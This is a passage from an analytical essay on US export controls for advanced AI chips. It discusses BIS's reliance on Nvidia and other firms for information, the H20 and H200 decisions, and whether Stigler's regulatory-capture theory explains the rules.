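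BIS depended much more on companies for knowledge of what they might build next. Kendler told Congress that the notification scheme of October 2023 would improve BIS's understanding of possible workarounds. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, but GAO reported in December 2024 that BIS had received 66 since the scheme began. The H20 fell outside the scheme. The agency could still have hired independent engineers to search for the best chip its draft limits allowed, the kind of search Ning and Wentzlaff did in 2025.

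BIS's knowledge of foreign rivals was less reliable. In December 2023 Kendler cited as a sign of success that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had removed its 14-nanometre process from the services listed on its website. But four months earlier Huawei had released a phone with a more advanced processor, which SMIC had presumably made. Intelligence agencies may have privately given BIS better information. American companies had their own information, but they had a strong reason to exaggerate foreign competition, as the computer makers did in the 1990s. By 2025 the government had its own estimate of how many advanced AI chips China could make, and it was low. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, nevertheless criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export.

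BIS depended on companies most for information about where chips went. Hiring more engineers would do little to reduce that dependence. BIS would need inspectors, better databases and a greater willingness to demand records.

### How the explanation changed over time

The third explanation best fits the chip limits from 2022 to 2024. The government knew enough to set strict rules without the industry's agreement, and it made some mistakes that consultation might have prevented. But companies did help with definitions, and the strictness came from the White House and the other departments. Commerce might have been more lenient on its own, since it reportedly wanted to allow a chip like the A800.

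The evidence suggests that after January 2025 BIS acted on the president's orders. Trump approved the H200 after talking to Huang, and BIS then set limits to fit that decision. In the 1990s the government had at least tried to show that foreign buyers could get similar computers elsewhere. BIS made no such argument for its January 2026 rule, so it did not need Nvidia's information to justify the rule. Huang influenced the policy by persuading Trump, who may well have relied on Nvidia for facts his own staff could once have supplied.

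Stigler's theory explains the controls less well as a whole. A government captured by the industry would hardly have restricted the H20, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars, or required licences for chips going to Malaysia. The theory better explains the exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule, although that exemption also had a plausible security reason.
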